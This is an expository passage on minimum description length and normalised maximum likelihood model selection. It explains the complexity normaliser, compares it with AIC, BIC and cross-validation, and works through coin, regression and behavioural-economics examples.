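Grünwald replies that a luckiness function need not express a belief. A Bayesian who gives some parameter values a high prior weight considers them likely to be true, or at least expects good predictions from acting as if they were. A high value of the luckiness function means only that the code will be short if the data happen to favour those values. Someone might favour simple distributions because they can be learned from little data, while expecting a richer class to do better once there is more. De Rooij similarly finds the contrast between "objective" and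 "subjective" codes somewhat misleading, because conclusions drawn from a luckiness code are not necessarily subjective.

This answers the complaint that the user must claim knowledge about the parameters, but the decision still depends on the choice, so the user has to check how much it matters. If two classes differ only in the shape of the distribution around an unknown centre, such as normal and Laplace distributions with known spread, the range of the centre multiplies both normalisers by $2a$, which cancels in the comparison. The range does affect the result when comparing Poisson with geometric distributions, or when only one of the classes has a free mean.

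In those cases we can repeat the comparison with every limit that seems reasonable. For 100 measurements with $\sigma = 1$, the limits 10 and 1,000 give different results only if the sample mean is between 0.296 and 0.424 away from zero. For 10,000 measurements, this range narrows to between 0.037 and 0.048.

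## How the normaliser penalises flexible model classes

When $C$ is finite, the NML score of a class is the negative logarithm of the maximised likelihood plus the complexity $\log_2 C$. The first term measures misfit. In a regression with normally distributed errors of known variance, for example, it is a constant plus a multiple of the sum of squared errors. The second term follows from dividing the maximised likelihood by $C$, so it doesn't have to be added separately.

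The second term describes how much the class can express about a data set of a given size. Grünwald, following Rissanen, interprets it as the amount of structure in the data and the first term as the amount of noise, but a particular data set may contain much less structure than the second term suggests. For ten tosses and the class of all coins, the second term is 2.22 bits even if the coin is fair and the sequence has no pattern.

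### Sharing one unit of probability

Grünwald (2000), in *Model Selection Based on Minimum Description Length*, traces the whole argument to the fact that there are only a few short codewords. A class that fits many data sets well cannot assign short codewords to all of them.

A simple case comes from economics. Reinhard Selten studied theories that list the outcomes they allow but give no probabilities. *Theory as data compression* turns such a theory into a model class. For each allowed outcome, the class contains a distribution that gives this outcome probability 1. It also contains one distribution that spreads its probability equally over all outcomes, so that a disallowed outcome still has a codeword. With 16 possible outcomes, the code lengths for a single observation are as follows:

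| Outcomes allowed | $C$ | Length of an allowed outcome | Length of any other outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.94 | 0.95 bits | 4.95 bits |
| 4 | 4.75 | 2.25 bits | 6.25 bits |
| 8 | 8.50 | 3.09 bits | 7.09 bits |
| 16 | 16 | 4 bits | – |

Every allowed outcome has a maximised likelihood of 1, so the raw score is 0 bits in every row. Dividing by the normaliser $C$ gives each allowed outcome a probability of $1/C$, which shrinks as the list of allowed outcomes grows. A theory that allows all 16 outcomes needs 4 bits, the same as a plain label for one of them, so it compresses nothing. The class with a perfect distribution for each sequence of ten tosses also compresses nothing.

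Selten scored a theory by the share of observations it allowed minus the share of possible outcomes it allowed. A theory that allows four of the 16 outcomes and is right half the time scores 0.25, better than guessing. But its code averages 4.25 bits per observation, longer than the four bits of a plain label. The theory must be right more than 56 per cent of the time to compress the data.

### What the normaliser counts

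For a class with a single distribution, $C$ is 1 and the complexity is zero. Adding a distribution $q$ to a class changes the maximised likelihood only where $q$ fits better than every existing member. It therefore raises $C$ by

$$\sum_x \max\{0,\; q(x) - m(x)\},$$

where $m$ is the maximised likelihood before the addition. This amount is never negative, so $C$ never falls. It is also at most 1, because the probabilities $q(x)$ add up to 1, and it equals 1 only if no existing member can produce any of the data that $q$ can produce. A class of $N$ distributions therefore has a $C$ of at most $N$, and reaches $N$ only if no two of them can produce the same data set.

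For the earlier class with a fair coin and a coin that lands heads with probability 0.6, $C$ is 1.1 for one toss. Adding a coin with bias 0.55 does not change $C$, because one of the other two coins fits each outcome better. For 1,000 tosses, adding the same coin raises $C$ by 0.78, because many sequences have a proportion of heads close to 0.55 and the new coin fits them best.

Grünwald expresses the shortfall from $N$ in terms of mistakes. Let $P_j$ be the probability under the $j$-th distribution, with parameter $\theta_j$. Grouping the data sets by the distribution that fits them best gives

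$$C = \sum_{j=1}^{N} P_j(\hat\theta = \theta_j) = N - \sum_{j=1}^{N} P_j(\hat\theta \neq \theta_j).$$

Each term of the last sum is the probability that data drawn from one distribution are more probable under another. For one toss, the fair coin lands heads with probability 0.5, and heads is more probable under the 0.6 coin. The 0.6 coin lands tails with probability 0.4, and tails is more probable under the fair coin. These two probabilities add to 0.9, so $C = 2 - 0.9 = 1.1$. If the observations are independent draws from one distribution, the terms approach zero as the sample grows, and $C$ approaches $N$.

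The class of nine coins with biases 0.1 to 0.9 shows this convergence, while the class of all coins has no such limit:

| Tosses | $C$ for nine coins | $C$ for all coins |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.12 | 2.50 |
| 10 | 3.36 | 4.66 |
| 100 | 6.99 | 13.21 |
| 1,000 | 8.99 | 40.30 |

*Introduction to minimum message length inference* (2022) describes the complexity as the logarithm of the number of distinguishable distributions in a class. For an infinite class, this is an interpretation rather than a literal count. With ten tosses, the class of all coins is as complex as 4.66 distributions that never produce the same data. This number grows with more tosses because coins with closer biases become distinguishable. The observed proportion of heads typically differs from the bias by up to $1/(2\sqrt{n})$, so quadrupling the number of tosses halves the difference in bias needed to tell two coins apart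 and roughly doubles $C$.

The same introduction also works through the case where only the number of heads is encoded. Three heads in ten tosses then take 4.13 bits, compared with 11.03 for a particular sequence with three heads. The complexity is 2.22 bits in both cases. Once the number of heads is known, the order of the tosses gives no further information about the coin's bias, so encoding the order adds to the misfit term and leaves $C$ unchanged.

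$C$ also doesn't depend on how we label the distributions. If we identified each coin by its odds instead of its probability of heads, each sequence would still have the same best-fitting coin, with the same likelihood.

### A fair coin or an unknown bias

Suppose a coin lands heads 510 times in 1,000 tosses. One model class contains only the fair coin, and its code uses 1,000 bits on every sequence. The other contains coins of every bias. Its best-fitting member has bias 0.51 and needs 999.71 bits, so the raw score favours this larger class, as it does for any number of heads except 500. Adding the larger class's complexity of 5.33 bits raises its code length to 1,005.04 bits, so the fair-coin class has the shorter code.

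Grünwald takes the difference between the two code lengths as the confidence in the decision. Here the difference is 5.04 bits, so the data are about 33 times as probable under the fair coin as under the NML distribution for all coins.

The bits saved by fitting the bias grow roughly with the square of the distance from 500 heads. The saving is 0.29 bits at 510 heads, 1.15 at 520 and 4.62 at 540. It first exceeds 5.33 bits at 543 heads, or equally at 457, and then by only 0.01 bits. A fair coin gives a count at least this far from 500 in 0.7 per cent of experiments. Since all sequences are equally likely under a fair coin, this is also the fraction of sequences that the NML code for all coins compresses below 1,000 bits.

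Choosing the fair coin at 510 heads does not mean that the bias is exactly one half. If the proportion of heads stays at 51 per cent, the class of all coins gives the shorter code length after about 26,600 tosses, because its saving grows in proportion to the number of tosses while its complexity grows only with the logarithm of that number. A common criticism of MDL is that the world is complicated, so simple models are unlikely to be true. Grünwald answers that preferring simple classes in small samples is a strategy for learning, not a belief about the world, and that the selected class can become more complex as data accumulate.

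### Penalties set by the number of parameters

AIC and BIC also add a term to the misfit, but that term depends only on the number of parameters and, for BIC, the sample size. The table below compares the scores for the class of all coins on the same 1,000 tosses. The last column gives the probability that each score selects this class when the coin is fair.

| Score | Added term | Total for 510 heads | Heads needed to beat the fair coin | Chance with a fair coin |
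|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw likelihood | 0 bits | 999.71 bits | 501 | 97.5% |
| AIC | 1.44 bits | 1,001.15 bits | 523 | 15% |
| BIC | 4.98 bits | 1,004.69 bits | 542 | 0.9% |
| NML | 5.33 bits | 1,005.04 bits | 543 | 0.7% |

Every score except the raw likelihood favours the fair coin at 510 heads, but AIC rejects it on much weaker evidence than NML does. With a million tosses, AIC still rejects a fair coin in 16 per cent of experiments, while NML's rate has fallen below 0.02 per cent. This counts against AIC if the aim is to find out whether the coin is fair, rather than to predict the next toss.

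BIC is close to NML here because it is the Fisher information approximation without the terms that do not grow with the sample size $n$. For a class with $k$ parameters, these are $-\tfrac{k}{2}\log_2 2\pi$ and the logarithm of the Fisher integral. For a fixed class, both become negligible relative to $\tfrac{k}{2}\log_2 n$, which BIC keeps, as $n$ grows. (Most textbooks multiply the whole score by two, which does not affect the ranking.) For the coin, the omitted terms are −1.33 and 1.65 bits, which nearly cancel. The remaining difference between BIC and NML, about 0.02 bits, is the error of the Fisher information approximation.

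BIC can penalise flexible model classes much more heavily than NML. In Roos and Zou's example with 10,000 symbols from an alphabet of four, the BIC penalty for Markov chains of order 4 is 5,102 bits, compared with an estimated NML penalty of 1,888 bits. For order 7, the penalties are about 327,000 and 16,100 bits. A high-order chain must therefore improve the fit far more to be selected by BIC than by NML.

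Grünwald uses this kind of discrepancy to reject the claim that MDL is equivalent to BIC, a claim made in Burnham and Anderson's 2002 textbook and elsewhere. The equivalence requires the number of parameters to stay fixed as the sample grows. Foster and Stine showed that when the number of parameters approaches the number of observations, each further parameter adds much less than $\tfrac12\log_2 n$ bits to the complexity. Grünwald considers the confusion excusable because Rissanen's early papers used the name "MDL criterion" for the BIC formula.

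### A penalty under another name?

A sceptic can point out that misfit plus a constant is the form of every penalised score. The literature often describes $\log_2 C$ this way: *Theory as data compression* calls it a complexity penalty, and *Description length of canonical and microcanonical models* (2023) says it penalises overly complex classes. Grünwald and Roos make the connection exact. They pool the distributions of all candidate classes, multiply the likelihood of each by $1/C$ for its class, and pick the distribution with the largest result. If all classes have names of equal length, that distribution always belongs to the class that NML selects. NML selection is therefore a form of penalised maximum likelihood, even if the penalty is called implicit.

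If we require the score to be a code length with the same regret on every data set, $\log_2 C$ is the only constant penalty that satisfies the Kraft inequality with equality. With a smaller constant no such code exists, and with a larger one some codewords go unused. The AIC and BIC penalties do not meet this condition for the class of all coins, but they are not arbitrary, since each is derived for another purpose.

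Requiring the probabilities to sum to 1 does not by itself determine the penalty. For 510 heads in 1,000 tosses, the code based on the equal-weight average of all coins is 4.66 bits longer than the best fit, compared with 5.33 bits for NML. For 1,000 heads, it is 9.97 bits longer. Someone can accept the coding theory but reject the worst-case argument for an equal excess on every sequence, and so prefer a different penalty.

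A stronger reason for treating $\log_2 C$ as more than a relabelled penalty is that it depends on how the model is fitted. For many classes, software finds only a local maximum of the likelihood. Grünwald notes that such a class can fit fewer patterns in practice than in principle, and recommends replacing the maximised likelihood with the likelihood at the estimate the software returns, both for the data and in the normaliser. This lowers the complexity. Similarly, someone who only uses the best of the nine coins with biases 0.1 to 0.9 has a complexity of 1.75 bits for ten tosses, compared with 2.22 bits when any bias is allowed. A penalty based on counting one parameter would be the same in both cases.

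Other critics have objected that description length is arbitrary because a different code would make different classes look simple. Grünwald replies that NML leaves no choice of code when the list of classes is finite and every $C$ is finite. That is correct, but the user has still chosen the classes and the criterion. The derivation also does not show that NML's trade-off between fit and complexity gives good results. Grünwald presents that as a "hope" and supports it with further interpretations of $C$, including the count of distinguishable distributions.

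### Coding the name of the class

An explicit term returns when there are many classes. Grünwald gives an extreme example in which every Markov chain with rational parameters is treated as its own class. Each class then has zero complexity, so NML selects a chain that gives the observed data probability 1. All the flexibility lies in the choice between classes, which the normaliser does not penalise.

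The remedy is to include the bits that name the class in the code length. If all the names were equally long, they would cancel in the comparison, but this is impossible for an infinite list of classes. Grünwald suggests using $2\log_2 k + 1$ bits for the $k$-th class, which satisfies the Kraft inequality and grows slowly. If the classes are Markov chains of order 0, 1, 2 and so on, the names add little to the total. Order 5 is the sixth class, so its name takes 6.2 bits, while its complexity in Roos and Zou's example is about 4,870 bits.

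In variable selection the names matter much more. A researcher has $m$ variables that might help to predict an outcome, and each subset of them defines a regression class. Grünwald and Roos first encode the number of variables in the subset, $k$, which has $m+1$ possible values, and then which $k$ variables they are. The name takes

$$\log_2(m+1) + \log_2\binom{m}{k} \text{ bits}.$$

With 1,000 candidates, this is 10.0 bits for the empty subset, 19.9 for a single variable and 52.9 for five.

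To see why these bits are needed, suppose that all 1,000 variables are useless and unrelated to one another, and that the errors are normal with known spread. The best variable will still typically reduce the misfit by about 8.3 bits by chance. If fitting one coefficient has a complexity of 5 bits, at least one variable beats the empty subset in nearly every data set. The 5 bits account for the choice of coefficient, but not for the choice among 1,000 variables. Naming a single variable takes 10 bits more than naming the empty subset, which raises the required saving to 15 bits. At least one of the useless variables reaches that in about one data set in 200.

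Names of equal length would not help here. There are $2^{1000}$ subsets, so every name would take 1,000 bits, and these would cancel when subsets are compared. The two-stage code works because it gives short names to the few small subsets and long names to the many subsets of middling size. The subset with all 1,000 variables also gets a short name, 10 bits, because it is the only one of its size, so the penalty for that class's flexibility comes from $C$ alone.

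As with a luckiness function, someone who chooses this code hopes that a few variables will predict well on their own, but need not believe that the others are irrelevant. Someone with a different hope could choose other code lengths.

The user also has to decide which distributions belong together in a class. The coins are a natural one-parameter class of first-order Markov chains, but Grünwald points out that we could instead choose the chains that repeat the previous toss with a fixed probability, whichever side it showed. Take the sequence 0101010101, with the first toss as given. Both classes have a complexity of 2.16 bits for the other nine tosses, because repeats and changes in the second class behave exactly like heads and tails in the first. The total code length for those nine tosses is 11.08 bits with the coins and 2.16 bits with the other class. MDL can compare the two classes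 if the user considers both, but it gives no precise rule for deciding which classes to consider. Grünwald accepts that this choice is arbitrary, and adds that AIC and cross-validation require the same decision.

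## Choosing between classes with the same number of parameters

AIC and BIC give two classes with the same number of parameters the same penalty, so they select whichever class fits better. The normalisers $C$ of the two classes can still differ.

Carlos Cueva's *Theory as data compression* gives an example small enough to check by hand. The possible outcomes are the 16 cells of a four-by-four grid. Each distribution gives its highest probability to one cell, called its centre. Every cell that touches the centre, including diagonally, gets a lower probability, and the other cells get less still. Both classes contain eight such distributions. In the first, the centres are close together, with seven filling two adjoining edges of the grid and the eighth just inside the corner where those edges meet. In the second, the centres alternate like the black squares of a chessboard.

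On the chessboard, every cell is a centre or touches one. The crowded class leaves three cells in the far corner that touch no centre, so its maximised likelihoods have a smaller sum. Suppose every distribution gives its centre a probability of 0.2 and each neighbour 0.09. Then the sum $C$ is 2.18 for the crowded class and 2.32 for the chessboard, and the complexities differ by 0.09 bits. The crowded class is therefore chosen on the six cells that both classes fit equally well.

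Exact sums are also possible for some real experiments. In 2020 Miettinen and colleagues published a prisoner's dilemma experiment in which one player moves first and the other responds. Each of 96 people stated a plan: what to do as first mover, how to respond to cooperation, and how to respond to defection. There are eight such plans. Cueva calculated $C$ for five theories of how people weigh their own payoff against the other player's, each with an added parameter for random error:

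| Theory | What people care about | Parameters besides error | $C$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfishness | own payoff | 0 | 2.24 |
| Altruism | own payoff plus a share of the other's | 1 | 3.95 |
| Homo moralis | own payoff, and what they would get if both acted alike | 1 | 3.86 |
| Inequity aversion | own payoff, less a cost for being behind or ahead | 2 | 3.81 |
| Conditional welfare | both payoffs, with weights that depend on who is ahead | 2 | 4.92 |

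Inequity aversion has one more parameter than altruism but a slightly lower $C$. Conditional welfare has the same number of parameters as inequity aversion, but it can make four of the eight plans practically certain, while inequity aversion can do this for three. Homo moralis gave the shortest average code, at 2.68 bits per person, compared with 3 bits for a plain label for one of the eight plans.

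### Fixing a total exactly or on average

Physicists and network scientists often choose between two classes with the same number of parameters, canonical and microcanonical models. Their data may be a table of zeros and ones recording, for example, which customers bought which products. A canonical model fixes the number of ones only on average. If the constraint is the total for the whole table, the canonical models are the class of coins, in which every entry is 1 with the same probability. A microcanonical model fixes the total exactly and gives all tables with that total the same probability.

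The microcanonical class always fits at least as well as the canonical class. For ten entries with five ones, its best member gives the table a probability of 1/252, compared with 1/1,024 for the best coin. But its $C$ is 11, compared with 4.66 for the coins, because the best-fit probabilities of the tables with a given total sum to 1 and there are eleven possible totals. With five ones, the microcanonical code takes 11.44 bits and the canonical code 12.22. With no ones, the canonical code is shorter, at 2.22 bits against 3.46.

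*Description length of canonical and microcanonical models* derives the general rule that the canonical class gives the shorter code length when its best-fitting member assigns the observed total a higher probability than the average of such best-fit probabilities over all possible totals. In large tables, this happens when fewer than about 11 per cent or more than about 89 per cent of the entries are ones. A comparison by fit alone could select the canonical class only if the two fits tied.

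If the models constrain only the total for the whole table, the difference in code length approaches a constant as the table grows, provided the proportion of ones stays fixed. This constant is 0.65 bits when half the entries are ones. If the models instead constrain each row's total, the differences add up across rows. For 1,000 rows of 100 entries, the microcanonical code is about 720 bits shorter if every row contains 50 ones, while the canonical code is about 460 bits shorter if every row contains five.

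### Groups of equal number but unequal size

A similar question arises in cluster analysis. *Model Selection by Normalized Maximum Likelihood* (Myung, Navarro and Pitt, 2006) gives an example with six learning curves. Each curve records how often people made mistakes while learning one of six ways to sort eight objects into two categories. Each curve has 16 points, and each point pools 640 right-or-wrong answers. Curves in the same group share one error probability at each point, so every division of the curves into two groups has 32 parameters.

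The complexity of a group rises with its size, but more and more slowly. Two groups of three curves are therefore about 6.7 bits more complex than a group of five and a single curve. For a fixed number of groups, the least complex division has one large group and leaves each remaining curve in a group of its own.

The division with the best NML score had four groups, the same ones that psychologists had found by looking at the curves. Among the other divisions Myung and colleagues listed, the next best had five groups and a code about 14 bits longer. The agreement with the psychologists is reassuring, but there is no independent record of the correct grouping.

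### Two theories of risky choice

Differences in $C$ matter in practice only if they lead to better choices. Researchers usually test this with a recovery simulation, in which they count how often a criterion selects the class that produced the data.

Cueva did this for two theories of how people value lotteries, each with two parameters. Expected utility attaches a utility of $(\omega + x)^\alpha$ to a payoff $x$, where $\omega$ stands for existing wealth and $\alpha$ sets how quickly extra money loses its appeal. The Dual Theory, which Menahem Yaari proposed in 1987, values money in proportion to its amount but distorts the probabilities. In the version tested here, a probability $p$ counts as

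$$w(p) = e^{-\delta(-\ln p)^\gamma}.$$

For each theory, Cueva generated 10,000 data sets with parameters drawn at random from fixed ranges. Each simulated person stated a certainty equivalent, the sure amount worth as much as the lottery, for each of 50 lotteries, which combined five probabilities with ten pairs of payoffs between 0 and 1. The answers included normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of a tenth of the gap between the lottery's two payoffs.

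When the data came from the Dual Theory, every criterion recovered it in about 99 per cent of cases or more. When the data came from expected utility, AIC and BIC recovered it in 48 per cent of cases, no better than guessing, while five-fold cross-validation recovered it in 68 per cent and MDL in 99 per cent. The complexity term in the MDL score was 1.88 nats for expected utility and 5.12 for the Dual Theory, a difference of 3.24 nats, or 4.7 bits.

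Both parameters of expected utility change how strongly people avoid risk, so they largely duplicate each other. With $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\omega = 1.5$, an even chance of 1 or nothing is worth 0.449. With $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\omega = 0.5$, it is worth 0.447. The difference is small compared with the error on that answer, which has a standard deviation of 0.1. The parameters of the Dual Theory have different effects. With $\gamma = 0.5$ and $\delta = 1$, a 10 per cent chance counts as 22 per cent and a 90 per cent chance as 72 per cent, so people like long shots but distrust near-certainties. Raising $\delta$ to 1.5 lowers these figures to 10 and 61 per cent. The Dual Theory can therefore match expected utility and still have flexibility left to fit the errors, while expected utility can't match most of the patterns that the Dual Theory allows.

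Cueva repeated the simulation over a grid of parameter values. MDL recovered expected utility in at least 96 per cent of cases at every point. It recovered the Dual Theory almost everywhere except near $\gamma = \delta = 1$, where people weigh probabilities correctly and the two theories make the same predictions. MDL began to miss the Dual Theory at smaller errors than the other criteria did, but it still recovered it in 89 per cent of cases when the standard deviation of the errors was 0.18 of the payoff gap.

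### How the complexities were calculated

All the complexities in these simulations come from the Fisher information approximation. For the two theories of risk, the integral covers $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ from 0 to 1 and all positive values of $\omega$ and $\delta$, a wider region than the one used to generate the data.

The complexity of 1.88 nats for expected utility is too low. For the same lotteries and noise, *Theory as data compression* reports 2.50 nats for expected utility with $\omega$ fixed at zero. This is a limiting case of the two-parameter theory, and enlarging a class can't lower its true complexity. The approximation fails here because the two parameters overlap so much that the predictions form a narrow strip, and it leaves out the edges of that strip. Using 2.50 would reduce the gap between the theories from 3.24 nats to 2.62. The Dual Theory would still be much more complex,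 but the published recovery rates used 1.88.

### The design of the experiment

When a theory has one parameter, its 50 predicted answers trace a curve in a 50-dimensional space as the parameter moves through its range. If we measure each prediction in units of its error's standard deviation, then under the same approximation $C$ is the length of this curve divided by $\sqrt{2\pi}$ (about 2.51).

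The length of the curve depends on which questions the experimenter asks. In the Dual Theory with $\delta = 1$, every probability counts as 0.37 at $\gamma = 0$ and at its true value at $\gamma = 1$. For lotteries with probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9, the curve between these extremes is about 22 units long and $C$ is about 8.8. If all the probabilities lie between 0.32 and 0.42, the curve is only 2.6 units long and $C$ is 1.04.

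Cueva compared this version of the Dual Theory with expected utility at $\omega = 0$, under three sets of 50 lotteries:

| Lotteries | Theory behind the data | Complexity | MDL | AIC and BIC | Cross-validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide range of payoffs and probabilities | Expected utility | 2.50 nats | 95% | 98% | 97% |
| | Dual Theory | 2.18 nats | >99% | 98% | 97% |
| Similar payoffs | Expected utility | 0.19 nats | 99% | 88% | 56% |
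| | Dual Theory | 2.18 nats | 94% | 96% | 97% |
| Similar probabilities | Expected utility | 1.97 nats | 96% | 98% | 99% |
| | Dual Theory | 0.04 nats | >99% | 88% | 49% |

With the wide range, all the criteria did well, though MDL was slightly worse than AIC at recovering expected utility. The narrow designs made one theory much less flexible than the other, and AIC, BIC and cross-validation then missed the less flexible theory more often. A researcher who can reasonably guess the size of the errors can calculate the complexities before collecting any data and see whether a planned experiment favours one theory.

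The lowest complexities in the table are too low because they leave out the two ends of the curve, which add about 1 to $C$, as the limits on a normal mean did earlier. Including the ends raises the 0.04 nats to about 0.7 and reduces the gap in the last design from 1.9 nats to about 1.4, but the order of the theories stays the same.

Cross-validation did worst in the narrow designs, where the questions hardly depend on a theory's parameter. This makes the estimate of that parameter unstable, along with the predictions for the answers left out, so the wrong theory can predict better than the right one. A researcher who only wants to predict further answers to similar questions may therefore prefer the choice that the table counts as a mistake.

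### Models of perception and categorisation

Psychologists had run the same kind of test much earlier. In *The Use of MDL to Select among Computational Models of Cognition*, Myung, Pitt and colleagues compared two pairs of models with equal parameter counts, again using the Fisher approximation.

The first pair describes how people combine two sources of information, such as the sound of a syllable and the sight of the speaker's lips. If the sources support an answer to degrees $\theta$ and $\lambda$, the linear integration model gives that answer the probability $(\theta+\lambda)/2$. The fuzzy logical model gives it the probability

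$$\frac{\theta\lambda}{\theta\lambda + (1-\theta)(1-\lambda)}.$$

When both degrees are 0.9, the linear model gives 0.9 and the fuzzy model 0.988. The fuzzy model's complexity is 8.74 nats higher, which Myung and colleagues interpret to mean that it contains about 6,200 distinguishable distributions for each one in the linear model.

The second pair describes how people assign an object to a category. The generalized context model compares the object with all the known members of each category, and the prototype model compares it with one typical member. Here the complexities differ by only 0.60 nats. The table gives the share of data sets for which each criterion found the right model:

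| Model behind the data | Sample size | AIC and BIC | MDL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzy logical | 20 | 100% | 89% |
| Linear integration | 20 | 49% | 100% |
| Fuzzy logical | 150 | 100% | 100% |
| Linear integration | 150 | 83% | 100% |
| Generalized context | 20 | 98% | 96% |
| Prototype | 20 | 85% | 93% |
| Generalized context | 150 | 99% | 99% |
| Prototype | 150 | 99% | 99% |

MDL helped most where the complexities differed most, but it also made mistakes of its own. In samples of 20, it rejected the fuzzy model for 11 per cent of the data sets that model had generated, because of the model's extra 8.74 nats of complexity. When the parameter counts are equal, the approximate gap in complexity does not grow with the sample size, whereas the difference in fit does, and these mistakes had disappeared in samples of 150.

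A criterion can score 100 per cent on one model by always selecting it, so the two rows for each pair are best read together. Averaged over both models at a sample size of 20, recovery rose from about 75 to about 95 per cent for the first pair, and from about 92 to about 95 per cent for the second.

### What the simulated data leave out

AIC and BIC here amount to comparing raw likelihoods, so NML's advantage over them shows that some correction for flexibility is better than none. It is weaker evidence for NML's particular correction. With two classes and a fixed experiment, any score that adds a constant penalty for each class to its misfit amounts to comparing the difference in fit with a single threshold. NML's threshold was 3.24 nats for the two-parameter theories of risk, and another method with a threshold of 2 or 4 nats might have done about as well.

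A better benchmark is the rule that makes the fewest mistakes on average. If the simulator uses both classes equally often and draws the parameters from a known distribution, this rule averages the probability that each class's members give the data, weighted by that distribution, and selects the class with the higher average. Neither Cueva nor Myung and colleagues report how often this rule succeeds, so it is unclear how many of the remaining mistakes a better method could have avoided.

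The choice of parameter values can also change which class is selected. Cueva simulated how people value a payment that arrives after a delay $t$, using two theories with two parameters each. Under hyperbolic discounting, the value falls as $(1+\gamma t)^{-\alpha/\gamma}$, and people become less impatient about longer delays. Under constant sensitivity, it falls as $e^{-(at)^b}$, and people become less impatient about longer delays when $b$ is below 1 and more impatient when $b$ is above 1. The complexity is 4.54 nats for hyperbolic discounting and 5.95 nats for constant sensitivity.

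For hyperbolic data, MDL selected the right theory in over 99 per cent of cases, compared with 62 per cent for AIC and BIC and 58 per cent for cross-validation. For constant-sensitivity data it succeeded in 90 per cent, but these data were generated with $b = 1.4$, which hyperbolic discounting cannot reproduce. In further simulations with constant-sensitivity data and $b$ at or below 1, MDL tended to select the hyperbolic theory, so it would have scored much worse if the main simulation had used $b = 0.7$. Selecting the hyperbolic theory for these data counts as a failure in a recovery test, though one can defend it as choosing the simpler of two nearly identical descriptions.

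In all these tests, the data came from one of the candidates. Real people probably follow none of these theories exactly, and we cannot infer from a recovery rate which class a criterion would select in that case, or whether that class would be useful.

### Real choices about risk and delay

Cueva also reanalysed two published experiments. The first, by Bruhin and colleagues, recorded certainty equivalents from 179 people for 50 lotteries each. The candidates ranged from plain expected value to a form of prospect theory with four parameters: two for the value of gains and losses, and $\gamma$ and $\delta$ for probabilities. Each criterion chose a model separately for every person:

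| Criterion | $\gamma$ only | $\gamma$ and $\delta$ | All four parameters | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDL | 86 | 56 | 15 | 22 |
| BIC | 49 | 70 | 44 | 16 |
| AIC | 29 | 53 | 76 | 21 |
| Cross-validation | 26 | 43 | 78 | 32 |

MDL assigned far more people to the simplest model of probability weighting. This is partly because an unknown error size requires a lower limit on the error's standard deviation. The experiment offered sure amounts in steps of a twentieth of the payoff gap, so Cueva set the limit at 1.4 per cent of the gap, the uncertainty those steps cause. That choice is sensible, but halving the limit would add about 0.69 nats for each parameter other than the error, and MDL would assign even more people to simple models. Comparisons between models with the same number of parameters would not change. Since nobody knows which model is right for each person, the table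 shows only that the criteria disagree.

The second experiment, by Abdellaoui and colleagues, measured how 67 people valued payments delayed by three months to four years. Cueva pooled the 402 answers. Constant sensitivity fitted them better than hyperbolic discounting by 0.30 nats, so AIC and BIC selected it, as did cross-validation. But the complexity of constant sensitivity was 0.94 nats higher, so MDL selected hyperbolic discounting, by 0.64 nats or 0.9 bits. The error in the complexity of expected utility was at least 0.62 nats, and an error of that size here would nearly eliminate the difference.

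## Two-part, Bayesian and predictive codes as substitutes

NML requires the normaliser $C$ and a fixed sample size $n$, and users often lack one or both. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) cites deep neural networks as an example where $C$ is intractable, since computing it would require finding the best fit to every possible data set. Someone who codes or forecasts data as they arrive may not know $n$. Other codes avoid these problems and still give each class a single code length, usually with somewhat higher worst-case regret.

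### When the sample size is unknown

The NML probability of starting with 00 depends on the planned number of tosses. It is 0.400 for two tosses and 0.397 for three, and it falls towards 0.375 as the number grows.

The difference is greater for long runs. Watanabe and colleagues compared the NML probability of a long run of heads with its probability as the start of a far longer sequence, and the code lengths differ by half a bit. They proved that a code that ignores $n$ could match NML's worst regret in the limit only if its regret on some sequences was at least about half a bit below NML's. They conjecture that no code that ignores $n$ can match it.

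Knowing $n$ does not make forecasting easy. For categories with unrestricted probabilities, fast algorithms give the NML probability of a complete sequence, but calculating the forecast for the next observation directly means adding up the probabilities of all possible continuations.

### Two-part codes

A two-part code first specifies one member of the class and then encodes the data with that member's code. The sender and receiver agree beforehand on a list of parameter values and give each value $\theta$ a codeword of $-\log_2 w(\theta)$ bits, where the weights $w(\theta)$ add up to 1. The sender picks the value that minimises the total code length, so the data $x$ get the probability $\max_\theta w(\theta)\,p_\theta(x)$.

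Suppose the list for two tosses contains the biases 0, 1/2 and 1, with names of equal length, $\log_2 3$ or 1.58 bits. The sequences 00 and 11 each take 1.58 bits, while 01 and 10 take 3.58. The corresponding probabilities are 1/3, 1/12, 1/12 and 1/3, which add up to only 5/6. The missing 1/6 belongs to codewords that the sender never uses, namely those that name the fair coin and then describe 00 or 11. In general,

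$$\sum_x \max_\theta w(\theta)\,p_\theta(x) \;\le\; \sum_x \sum_\theta w(\theta)\,p_\theta(x) \;=\; \sum_\theta w(\theta) \;=\; 1,$$

and the total is below 1 whenever two values on the list can produce the same data.

The list must not be too coarse or too fine. An error of $\varepsilon$ in the parameter lengthens the description of the data by about $\tfrac{n}{2} I(\theta)\,\varepsilon^2$ nats, where $I(\theta)$ is the Fisher information, and halving the spacing makes each name one bit longer. If the largest error is half the spacing, the best compromise for that error is a spacing of $2/\sqrt{nI(\theta)}$. For a nearly fair coin this is about $1/\sqrt{n}$, or 0.1 for a hundred tosses. Quadrupling the number of tosses halves the best spacing and adds one bit to each name, so the names grow like $\tfrac12 \log_2 n$, as NML's complexity does.

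The biases should also be closer together near 0 and 1, where the Fisher information is larger. For a hundred tosses and eleven evenly spaced biases, the worst regret is 13.75 bits, on sequences with a single head or a single tail. Using the biases 0, 0.024, 0.095, 0.206, 0.345, 0.5 and their mirror images instead reduces the worst regret to 5.18 bits.

Rissanen's 1996 paper removed the waste by using what the receiver learns from the coin's name. If the sender chose the fair coin for two tosses, the receiver knows that the sequence is 01 or 10, so one more bit is enough instead of two. The code lengths are then 1.58 bits for 00 and 11 and 2.58 bits for 01 and 10, the same as for the equal-weight average of all coins. Shortening the names of the biases 0 and 1 to 1.32 bits and lengthening the fair coin's name to 2.32 bits then gives the NML code.

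Wallace and David Dowe objected to this step in *Refinements of MDL and MML Coding*. Once the code uses the name in this way, a finer list never makes the description longer, so we can refine it until there is one name for each possible number of heads. The name for seven heads in ten could then stand for a bias of 0.7 or 0.6 without changing any code length, because the rest of the message only has to pick one of the 120 possible orders. The code therefore gives no reason to prefer 0.7 as an estimate, whereas an ordinary two-part code does, and also indicates how precisely to state the estimate.

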